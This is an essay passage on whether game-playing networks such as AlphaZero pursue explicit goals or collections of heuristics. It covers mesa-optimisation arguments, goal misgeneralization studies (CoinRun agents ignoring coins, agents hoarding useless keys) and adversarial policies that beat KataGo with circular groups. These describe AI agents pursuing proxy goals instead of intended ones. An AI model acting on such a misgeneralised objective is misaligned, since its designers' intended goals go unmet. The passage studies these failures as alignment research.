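The value head plays better than the policy head in both programs. In AlphaZero its lead is 215 points, which corresponds to scoring about 78 per cent against the policy head. But the comparison favours the value head, because it can only rank moves by evaluating the position after each one. That lets it look one move ahead and takes about 30 passes through the network per turn, while the policy head takes one. The figures don't measure how much weaker the full program would be if someone replaced one head and kept the search. They do show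 that the policy head plays good chess without search or the value head's output, so something in the network besides that output carries a lot of information about which moves win.

### When the two heads disagree

The two heads share a trunk, but the loss doesn't require them to agree about who is winning. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) found that they can contradict each other. The researchers trained small AlphaZero networks on tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. These games are solved, meaning that a computer can work out the correct result of a position.

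In ordinary tic-tac-toe, every legal position could be checked. The program learned to play perfectly, yet its value head was badly wrong in some positions, confidently predicting a loss where the player to move could win. In some of these, the policy head still picked the winning move. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. A program that plays well avoids most such positions, and search can make up for a bad value in those it does reach, so the problem doesn't show in its results.

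Neumann and Gros found a related pattern in Connect Four. They compared their agents' value estimates with the results of perfect play and ranked the positions by how often they came up. Errors were larger on the rarer positions, even though these were mostly later in the game and took an exact solver far less time. So the value head's accuracy was more closely related to how often a position came up than to how hard it was to solve, as one would expect from a network that has fitted the positions it saw.

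To find positions that a trained program misjudges in the larger games, Grupen and colleagues made it play its lowest-rated move every turn for 100,000 games. They then collected the endgame positions where the squared error of the value output was above 1, out of a possible 4. They found 10,241 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. The errors are easy to find this way, but the counts don't measure how often they would occur in normal play.

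Grupen and colleagues also proposed a measure of disagreement between the values and the search. It takes the value *v* of the position after each move, gives each move a probability proportional to *e*^*v*, and calculates how far the search's probabilities diverge from these. The divergence can be well above zero even when the two agree perfectly about the best move. Suppose a Connect Four position has one winning move and six losing ones, and the value head scores all seven correctly at +1 or −1. The formula gives the winning move only 55 per cent. If the search gives it 100 per cent, the divergence is about 0.59. The average they report for AlphaZero on their Connect Four positions is 0.975, so a good part of it could come from the formula rather than from real disagreement. The formula may also explain why, in tic-tac-toe, a version trained from random starting positions had very accurate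 values but scored worse on the measure than ordinary AlphaZero.

The individual contradictions don't depend on the measure, and they matter more here. If the policy head can find a winning move while the value head predicts a loss, then the policy head isn't simply selecting the move that leads to the best value. The trunk could still contain an estimate of winning that the policy head uses and the value head reads poorly. But a good value output doesn't guarantee that the policy head uses the same information.

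### What the policy head learns from the search

The policy head might learn the search's objective, and so suggest good moves in unfamiliar positions, or it might memorise which moves the search tends to favour in familiar ones. *When Search Teaches Style* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that bears on this question. It used a tactical rule that recognises forced moves, such as blocking an opponent about to get five in a row in Gomoku, or rescuing stones that could be captured next turn in Go. During training, the rule intervened in the search at the current position, and its strict form restricted the search to the forced moves. The network never received the rule's output as an input, so it could learn the behaviour only from the search's choices and the games that followed.

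Li and colleagues then tested each network with the rule switched on or off. The table shows how often the program found a correct defence when it needed one.

| Game | Training | Rule off in the test | Rule on in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku, 9×9 | Without the rule | 13.8% | 100% |
| Gomoku, 9×9 | With the strict rule | 26.3% | 100% |
| Go, 19×19 | Without the rule | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Go, 19×19 | With the strict rule | 33.8% | 99.6% |

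The right-hand column is high by design, because the rule leaves the program little choice. The middle column shows that some of the behaviour remained in the network without the rule, but most of it disappeared. A milder form of the rule, which raised the probabilities of tactical moves without forbidding any moves, taught the networks almost as much, at 26.5 per cent in Gomoku and 31.6 per cent in Go.

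With the rule off, the program still ran 32 ordinary simulations per move, so its moves didn't come from the policy head alone. Li and colleagues also recorded the policy head's own probabilities. In Go, the probability it gave to correct tactical moves rose from 0.3 to 24 per cent, so it had learned to propose these moves itself. In Gomoku, the probability rose only from 2.5 to 3.4 per cent, which was apparently enough to change which move ranked first after the search.

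They then changed the patterns on the board. On Gomoku patterns of the kinds used in training, the network trained with the strict rule defended correctly in 47 of 271 cases with the rule off, and the network trained without it in none. On unfamiliar patterns, the two networks defended correctly in 67 and 48 of 1,500 cases, respectively. The rule, when switched on, solved 1,461 of them. So the network trained with the rule had learned something about particular patterns, but hardly anything as general as "stop the opponent from winning next move".

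That is how a collection of heuristics would behave, and it shows that a network can learn to imitate a search without becoming as general as the search. I would not apply this conclusion to AlphaZero's policy head, though.

The Go networks trained on about 1,300 games, compared with 21 million for AlphaZero. The result on unfamiliar patterns comes from one training run in one game.

### Turner and Gwern on what AlphaZero optimises

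AI alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward is not the optimisation target, meaning that a reward signal shapes a system during training but the trained system need not aim at reward. The writer Gwern Branwen objected in a forum discussion that AlphaZero is an obvious exception, because it plans towards the signal that trained it.

Turner replied that the claim holds even for AlphaZero. Training uses the reward signal to teach the network to evaluate positions, and the search then builds on those evaluations. The whole system may therefore optimise something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces, or something stranger, rather than the reward signal itself. Turner said he would agree with Gwern if most of the system's optimising came from a search that worked directly on the reward, but he didn't think it did.

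Gwern answered that the search converges on the truth. If the search expands the tree far enough, every line ends in a finished game with its true score, and these scores correct any errors in the network's estimates. The network is then a cache, a store of results that saves the search from repeating work, and adding a cache to a calculation doesn't change what it calculates. Gwern also pointed out that such programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, and take big risks when they are behind. That makes sense for a program whose search passes back only wins and losses, not the margin.

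Part of the disagreement arises because Turner counts winning itself as a mere correlate of reward, since reward is a number in the training program and winning happens on the board. AlphaZero's program calculates reward from the result of the game, so the two always match. Capturing pieces is the correlate that matters here, because in any game a player can capture more pieces and still lose.

Gwern is right on that point if the search is unlimited. The exploration term makes the search return to every move, and in the queen sacrifice it found a mate even though both heads' outputs were wrong. But it needed 43 simulations to do so, in a position with two moves and a mate three single moves away. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second in chess, or 4.8 million in a one-minute turn. With 30 legal moves per position, there are over 24 million ways to play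 just the next five single moves. AlphaZero looks much deeper than that along a few lines by ignoring most of the others, but in the opening and middlegame most of its simulations stop at an unfinished position and use the value head's estimate.

So in practice AlphaZero mostly maximises the value head's estimate, with exact results mixed in where the search reaches them. If the estimate overvalues material in some kind of position, the search will favour winning material there until it looks far enough ahead to find the harm. The comparison with a cache misses this. A cache returns answers that someone has already worked out, while the value head has to estimate positions that no search has examined, and Grupen and colleagues found its worst errors in those positions. Gwern's examples of safe play are good evidence that such programs don't pursue the margin of victory, but they don't rule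 out other proxies.

A commenter on another of Turner's posts, *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong*, pointed out that systems like AlphaGo combine a part that maximises reward directly with learned heuristics that guide it, and that these heuristics are distilled from the search's output. Turner agreed with several of the commenter's points and added that he had already granted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, does maximise reward.

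### A network that maximises win probability without a search

A program without tree search can also have the goal built into how it chooses moves. Ruoss and colleagues showed this with transformers of up to 270 million weights. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the win percentage for every legal move in every position, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. One version of their network learned to predict these estimates. To play, a short piece of code runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted win percentage. The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

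Here the goal is explicit by construction. Anyone could make the program play for a loss by having the code pick the lowest number instead. Whether the number really follows the chance of winning is a separate matter. Stockfish rates positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Ruoss and colleagues converted its ratings with the formula

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59 per cent and one of nine pawns becomes 96.5 per cent. Like the counting player's tanh formula, the conversion never changes which move ranks first, so the result is only as good as the rating that goes in. Stockfish 16's rating is far better than a count of pieces because it comes from a search and a neural network. But that network learned from an earlier Stockfish that relied on human heuristics, so a goal can be explicit by construction and still derive from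 proxies.

The program also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Whenever Stockfish found a forced mate, Ruoss and colleagues recorded a win probability of 100 per cent, however many moves the mate would take. Their network sorts its predictions into 128 bands, each about 0.8 percentage points wide, so in a very strong position several moves can fall in the top band. The program then chose among them more or less at random. In one game against a human, a small version of the network played a check that led to mate in five moves when it could have forced mate in three. The program has no memory of its previous moves, so it could switch plans from one turn to the next. It sometimes drew or even lost won games this way.

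This delay has the same cause as the Hex agent's, but it also shows a flaw in the prediction. A forced mate is a certain win only if the player goes on to deliver it, and this program might not. AlphaZero's value head learns from games that AlphaZero itself finished, so if AlphaZero often failed to win from such positions, their values would fall. Ruoss and colleagues instead added a workaround for play on Lichess. If the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest.

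Another version of the network learned only to name Stockfish's best move. Among small networks, this version solved 65.7 per cent of puzzles and the win-percentage version solved 83.3 per cent. Ruoss and colleagues attributed most of this gap to the amount of training data rather than to having an explicit goal, because the win-percentage version had trained on about thirty times as much data and they had also compared the two with equal data. In their main tournament, the largest win-percentage network scored 2299 and Leela's policy head 2292, a difference well within the margin of error. The first maximises a predicted win percentage and the second only outputs move probabilities, but this difference can't be inferred from their playing strength.

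The question is therefore settled for AlphaZero's search, which uses an explicit estimate of the result because its programmers built it that way. For the value head, the remaining question is narrower: whether its output still tracks the result when material and other proxies suggest a different one. The whole question is still open for the policy head, which chooses a move in a single pass. It shares a trunk with the value head, so it could be using a prediction of the result, but it might not be. Leela's policy head reads only two squares for each move. If an estimate of the result guides its choice, some trace of that estimate must have reached those two squares by the last layer, where researchers can look for it.

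## Reasons to expect an explicit goal or a set of heuristics

Whether researchers should expect to find an explicit goal or a set of heuristics in a trained network depends on the kind of network that gradient descent tends to produce. There are arguments for both, and each depends on assumptions about training. AlphaZero doesn't meet all of these assumptions.

### Short descriptions

Writing down what to do in every situation takes much more space than writing down an objective and a general method for pursuing it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long, complicated maze, where a list of all the turns would be long but a program that finds a path through any maze is fairly short. If training favours short programs, it could produce the general maze solver even when it only uses one maze. They think chess is similar, because one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works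 in every position.

This assumes that gradient descent favours short descriptions, which is far from obvious. A network has the same number of weights whatever it computes, and AlphaZero's loss penalises large weights, not long lists of rules. Hubinger and colleagues contrast deep learning, which sets each weight directly, with evolution, which has to compress the specification of a brain into a much smaller amount of DNA. They still expect nearly all training methods to have some bias towards simplicity, partly because networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. But a network could compute a simple function from positions to moves without using a goal and a search.

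A short program can also be slow. A practical program can't follow every line of play to the end, so it has to estimate who is winning, and a good estimate takes a lot of stored knowledge. So although the goal and the search may be compact, the evaluation that AlphaZero's network has to learn is not.

Compression also doesn't require one fixed objective. A chess network could save space with a compact rule that sets a different target for each kind of position, such as attacking an exposed king or promoting a pawn in the endgame. It would then have several objectives without a single variable for winning.

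### Varied tasks and limited data

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search copes better with variety, and they give a simple model of why. Training has a budget of *P* bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. There are *N* situations, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a network that does *x* bits of optimisation itself, in whatever situation it meets. It divides the remaining bits among the *N* situations, so each situation receives

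(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose, using invented values, that *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With 10 situations, tuning alone provides 1,000 bits for each, and the best choice, *x* = 5, raises that to only 1,002.5. With 1,000 situations, tuning alone provides 10 bits for each, while using all of *P* for the network's own search provides 100.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important one for chess is that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. An extra queen is useful in almost every chess position, so a heuristic learned once in training will serve in millions of them. Chess is far more regular than, for example, an invented game where running the moves through a cryptographic scrambling function decides the winner. Rules of thumb would be useless in that game, and a player would have to calculate every continuation.

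In 2019 they suggested that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela's policy head plays well in a single forward pass, and Jenner and colleagues report evidence that it looks ahead. Its playing strength alone doesn't show this, since a large enough set of heuristics might play as well.

Ngo and colleagues expect training to push networks towards internally represented goals as developers build architectures that can support planning. They reason that planning is often an efficient way to use limited data, and that people rely on it where actions have distant consequences. Neither reason applies strongly to AlphaZero. It trained on 44 million games of chess, and its policy head doesn't have to connect a move with a result many moves later, because the search supplies a target for every move. Training would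 push an agent much harder towards planning if it had to learn a long task from a few attempts.

### Speed and the outside search

A single pass through a network has a fixed depth. Each of the 15 layers in Leela's network can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another usually has to happen in a later layer. In AlphaZero's search, each of the 800 simulations depends on the counts from the previous ones, so a 15-layer network can't copy the search step by step, although it might compare several short lines of play in parallel.

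Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on running time to favour heuristics, because useful rules can be worked out during training, leaving the network only to apply them. They add that a system with a built-in search benefits less from learning another one. AlphaZero has both a limit on running time and a built-in search. But its policy head is trained to predict the move the search chooses, including in positions where only calculation finds the right one. The built-in search therefore makes planning inside the network less necessary but also trains the policy head to imitate a planner, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

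Carlsmith thinks that pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of environments favours habits, while pressure to adapt to many environments favours explicit reasoning. He illustrates such habits with people, who may take a cookie when they pass the jar without having decided to, or follow the rule that honesty is the best policy without calculating when honesty benefits them. Chess is hard to classify because its rules never change but its positions vary enormously.

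In any case, a lack of time counts against long searches more than against explicit goals, which don't require a search.

The need for speed may also affect which goal a network learns. Hubinger and colleagues describe how a proxy goal saves a network from computing what leads to the end goal, because training has done that work in advance. People care about food and about avoiding pain, which helped their ancestors to reproduce. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A chess network with few layers to spare might likewise compare moves by material and king safety, which would give it an explicit objective other than winning.

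AlphaZero's value head is less prone to this than most networks, because its training penalises wrong predictions of the result even when they lead to good moves. Hubinger and colleagues recommend training a network to predict the objective for this reason, but they warn that the training data still won't determine what it predicts in unfamiliar situations.

### What training reinforces

Turner's claim that reward is not the optimisation target leads to a different argument for heuristics. When an agent receives reward, the update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. If a maze agent turned left because it saw a coin and was rewarded, it becomes more likely to turn towards coins, whether or not anything inside it represents reward. Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory. On their account, training produces many "shards", which are sets of computations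 that activate in certain situations and steer the agent towards things associated with past reward. A chess-playing agent might have one shard for capturing undefended pieces and another for attacking exposed kings.

The argument applies to agents that learn from rewards for their own actions, but AlphaZero's network doesn't learn that way. Its policy head learns to imitate the search, so an update can strengthen the computations behind a move that the head had ranked low, as in the queen sacrifice. The value head learns from its errors in predicting the game's result, so training strengthens a feature such as material where it improves the prediction and weakens it where it makes the prediction worse. This steadily pushes the value head away from crude proxies, at least in positions that come up in training.

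Shard theory is more persuasive if the heuristics a network learns first tend to stay. Gradient descent takes small steps, and each step has to reduce the loss, at least roughly. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an optimisation algorithm may be of little use until a large part of it is in place, so training may never reach it. A network with only half a set of heuristics, by contrast, can already play passable chess. Once the heuristics predict most results correctly, only a small error remains to push the network towards anything better.

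### From narrow heuristics to a broader goal

Heuristics might also develop into a goal. Richard Ngo describes a process he calls value systematisation, in which a system comes to treat its earlier, narrower values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A chess network that first favoured winning pieces, exposing the opponent's king and promoting pawns could come to represent all of these as ways to win the game.

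Ngo and colleagues make a related argument from simplicity: "follow instructions" may be easier for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English", because it has fewer conditions. They cite InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French. This is good evidence that a learned behaviour can spread beyond its training examples, but weaker evidence that separate heuristics merge. The model's earlier training data included French text, so it may have had a representation of instructions that covered both languages from the start.

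A broader goal may still be a proxy. A network could combine "win pawns" and "win rooks" into "win material", which is simpler than a list of separate goals but still isn't the same as winning the game. To learn the difference, it needs training positions where the side with less material wins, as happens after some sacrifices. AlphaZero's value head is trained on many such positions, and it would lower its loss on them by tracking the result instead of material. But adding another exception to the material rule would also lower the loss, and we can't tell from the arguments above which of these gradient descent will find first.

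### Modular addition and the effect of weight decay

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) watched a much smaller network replace memorised answers with a general method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. Their numbers wrapped around at 113. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

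The network learned to represent numbers as angles. For a frequency *k*, it turns the number *a* into a rotation by 2π*ka*/113. It combines the rotations for *a* and *b*, then scores each possible answer *c* by

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

The right answer gives this its maximum value, 1. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, however, that with a single frequency, wrong answers close to the right one can score almost as well. When *k* is 1, the numbers on either side of the right answer score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers next to it about −2.

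These five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of them raised the loss a lot, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. So the network was using this method, and the other components slightly interfered with it.

For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the answers. Over the next 8,000, it gradually developed the rotation method but still did badly on new pairs. Then, as it shed the memorised answers, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump called grokking.

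The network never switched from memorisation to the rotation method without weight decay (which keeps shrinking the weights during training) or a similar restraint. Weaker weight decay delayed the switch considerably. Nanda and colleagues explain that the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favours it once both methods solve the task.

This gives some support to the argument from compression, but the preference came from a penalty on large weights and not from gradient descent alone. AlphaZero's loss has a similar penalty, but AlphaZero also trains on so many positions that memorisation is a poor option from the start. The real alternatives are heuristics and a more general method, and nobody has shown that the general method needs smaller weights than heuristics do in chess.

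Later studies disagree with parts of this account. Zhong and colleagues (2023) argued that changing the attention layer leads networks to learn a different method, which they called Pizza, instead of the Clock method that Nanda and colleagues had described. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and found that the supposed Clock and Pizza networks represented the numbers in almost the same way. They concluded that the Clock representation is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

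*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes a template that covers both. Each first-layer neuron responds to a group of possible answers that includes the right one, and the network picks the answer where the groups overlap. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) likewise finds that single neurons in two-layer networks give noisy signals, whose errors cancel in a kind of majority vote.

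This looks a lot like a set of heuristics if you examine one neuron at a time. It counts as one algorithm because the neurons all follow the same pattern and together cover every case, including pairs that were not in the training data.

A method can also be hard to recognise if researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Furuta and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) extends the clock analysis to multiplication using discrete logarithms, which relabel the numbers so that multiplying them becomes adding their labels. A chess network that seems to contain only a tangle of heuristics might likewise have a simpler description that nobody has found.

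### Ordinary arithmetic and Othello

Language models do ordinary arithmetic in a less orderly way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find the components that affected the answer, and these accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for each of the four arithmetic operations.

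They then compared the arithmetic problems that activated each neuron with a list of simple patterns. If the overlap with a pattern was above 60 per cent, they counted the neuron as a heuristic of that type. They could classify 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way. One neuron, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Many such neurons together can usually find the answer, though none can find it alone.

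Switching off one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. The effect on other sums was usually smaller. The model still got many of the affected sums right because several other heuristics applied to each of them.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through its training. They started with the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic, and found no other method that the heuristics later replaced. In earlier versions, the heuristics that survived to the end already contributed 79 per cent of the total effect of heuristics on average. So early heuristics can last, as one would expect from shard theory, although the memorised answers in modular addition did not.

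The researchers drew up the list of patterns themselves, which could make the model look more like a set of human rules than it is. They also note that these models read a number such as 226 as a single token, so the models can't easily use the digit-by-digit method that children learn. The contrast with modular addition is partly a matter of description, since in both cases many neurons each narrow down the answer. Accuracy differs more clearly. The modular network was almost perfect on new pairs, while Llama3-8B still gets some sums wrong. The modular network also trained for 40,000 passes on one small task, whereas arithmetic is a tiny part of what a language model learns.

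There is a similar result for OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), jylin, Karvonen and colleagues reported that it does this with many separate rules. Nikankin and colleagues remark that heuristics are enough to predict legal moves reliably, whereas no heuristic is likely to work for all of arithmetic.

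Representing winning would not have helped OthelloGPT in training, because any legal move counted as correct, whether it won or lost. The arithmetic networks were likewise trained only to give the right answer. These studies therefore show how networks calculate, but not whether a network chooses its actions by predicting an outcome.

A chess network has something in common with each of them. Like the modular network, it trains for a long time on a single task, but nobody knows a short, exact method for judging a chess position. The value head therefore most likely estimates the result by combining many heuristics. The policy head is harder to predict, because its training rewards good moves whether or not they depend on such an estimate.

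## Testing play where winning and its usual signs come apart

A behavioural test needs a precise statement of the end goal and of each proxy that might have replaced it. The researcher looks for situations where the goal and the proxies would lead to different actions, and writes down what each hypothesis predicts before running the system. In chess, the endgame with a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board is a good test case, because the same material can win or only draw, depending on whether the bishop controls the corner where the pawn would promote.

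A researcher could build matched pairs of positions from this endgame. In both positions, White can either trade pieces to reach the endgame four points ahead, or stay only two points ahead in a position that White usually wins. The positions differ only in the colour of the bishop's squares, which determines whether it controls the corner. A network that follows the expected result should trade only when the bishop controls the corner, while one that counts material should trade in both positions.

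The pairs also help check that the network can make either choice. If it declines every trade, or makes the winning trade and then fails to win, the test reveals little about its goal. Even a perfect record wouldn't be conclusive, because human players learn this endgame as a special case and a network could too. The test would also need other kinds of position, such as sacrifices and blocked positions where extra pieces can't break through.

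### CoinRun and keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of this kind on simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, which gave it plenty of practice with obstacles. But the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, so the agent had no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places after training, the agent still made its way skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

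An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the real coin slightly less often than the invisible one, so the coin may have slightly affected its behaviour.

Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A few levels in which the goal and the proxy differ can therefore change what an agent learns. AlphaZero's training similarly discourages reliance on crude material counting, but a proxy that fails only in positions that self-play hardly ever reaches could survive.

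Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, so the CoinRun agent has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts future reward. They compared the critic's predictions on 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no significant difference, but the predictions were much higher at the end of the level. The agent might therefore have learned to reach the wall at the end or simply to move right. To test which, they let the agent walk through the wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it got there, although the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall. The actor's behaviour fits "move right" and the critic's predictions fit "reach the wall", so the two had learned different proxies.

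In another of their games, keys and chests, the agent needs a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent usually collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless and collecting the extra keys delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of a level trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

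*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this game to explain which levels make good tests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them a little too early but still opens chests, so its behaviour looks nearly normal. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys it can't use. Similarly, a chess network that valued material for its own sake would look normal in most games.

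Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of ability. They asked whether pursuit of some reward explains the agent's path better than a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. They tested this on scripted paths through a grid. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, the method gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that the agent was pursuing some reward. For paths on which the agent moved at random until it reached a memorised route, the probability was 7 per cent. The method needs a list of possible goals, which is easy to write for squares on a grid but very hard for chess.

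An agent can competently pursue the wrong goal without representing that goal internally. The CoinRun agent could be following rules such as "move right" and "jump over obstacles", with no internal variable for the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

### The circular groups that KataGo misjudges

KataGo is an open-source Go program that trains by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero and is far stronger than any human. In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

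Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and its training used about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program learned to form a group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones, and then to surround the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them, and the attacker captures the ring.

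The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo stronger than the best humans. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer. Yet the attacker plays so badly in general that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

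KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47 per cent of games against the new version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested a later version of KataGo and two other defences. One defence alternated between training KataGo and training a new attacker, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. They trained an attacker against each:

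| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on the attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that, unlike the others, didn't use circular groups. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where it would need to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. The attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well against deeper searches. The network had information about which moves were illegal under this rule, because one of its inputs marks them.

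### Why the networks misjudge them

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suggested that its network judges whether a group is safe by a local method. For example, each layer might pass a partial count of eyes from stone to stone. In a large ring, the count could travel all the way round, and the network could count the same eye more than once. In training, a group with two or more eyes is almost always safe whatever surrounds it, so a network that overcounts eyes would be very confident that the ring is safe. Wu also estimated that large rings with nothing else to make them safe occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so training does little to correct the error.

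The transformer's losses are evidence against convolution being the cause, since a transformer can move information between distant points in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to exploit the ring and so never learn to defend it. They acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolution with transformer layers handled circular groups better than a purely convolutional one, so the architecture may still have some effect.

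A shortage of training examples doesn't fully explain KataGo's losses either. In each round of the nine-round defence, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker, and it learned to beat the attackers it had met. A new attacker could then win with a slightly different kind of ring, although humans find all these versions about equally easy to defend against. This suggests that KataGo had learned corrections for particular kinds of ring rather than the general rule for when a ring is safe.

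Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero (not the chess engine Leela), makes a related mistake. Its users have collected positions where the network fails to detect that a large group is one move from capture. Counting liberties exactly is easy for a conventional program, so these errors suggest that the network relies on heuristics that usually give the right answer. The network may also track something more useful than the literal count. If a group has two liberties but the opponent has to make a preparatory move before filling one of them, capturing the group takes three moves, and a strong player cares more about that number than about the liberty count. A probe for only the literal count could therefore miss what the network has learned.

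### Where strong play falls short of exact play

In small games, researchers can compare a program's moves with perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) does this for AlphaZero-style agents in Connect Four and Chomp. Chomp starts with a rectangular grid of squares. Players take turns removing a square, along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned square in the top left corner loses.

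The Connect Four agent chose a move that the exact solver rated best 78.5 per cent of the time. In positions where a winning move existed, the Chomp agents did so 60.9 per cent of the time on a 9×10 board and 47.4 per cent on a 10×11 board. All 60 games for each board contained at least one error.

The Connect Four figure makes the agent look worse than it was, because the solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher. An agent trained only on the result isn't rewarded for either, so some of its "errors" may have been winning moves. Others were real errors, such as its first move in a sample game, which gave the opponent a forced win. Chomp avoids this problem because its solver counts any winning move as correct. The agents trained on only 7,000 games for each Chomp board and 14,000 for Connect Four, so these results don't show what AlphaZero could have learned from millions of games.

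On square Chomp boards, the agents played the winning side perfectly in the sample games that Kong and colleagues show. The first player can win on these boards by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then taking as many squares from one as the opponent just took from the other. The agents' moves match this strategy exactly. Nobody knows such a simple strategy for rectangular boards in general, and there the agents played well only once few squares remained. An agent that had learned the copying rule would play like this, but so would one that estimated the winner and found square boards easier.

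Kong and colleagues then gave the network an extra training signal that rewarded it for predicting the solver's best moves. With the same network design and search, the agent played all 60 games on the 10×11 board without a mistake, so the earlier failures weren't caused by the network being too small to learn the right moves. But it still chose a winning move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions on that board. The improvement isn't evidence of an explicit goal, because the extra signal taught the network which moves to make without requiring it to predict who would win.

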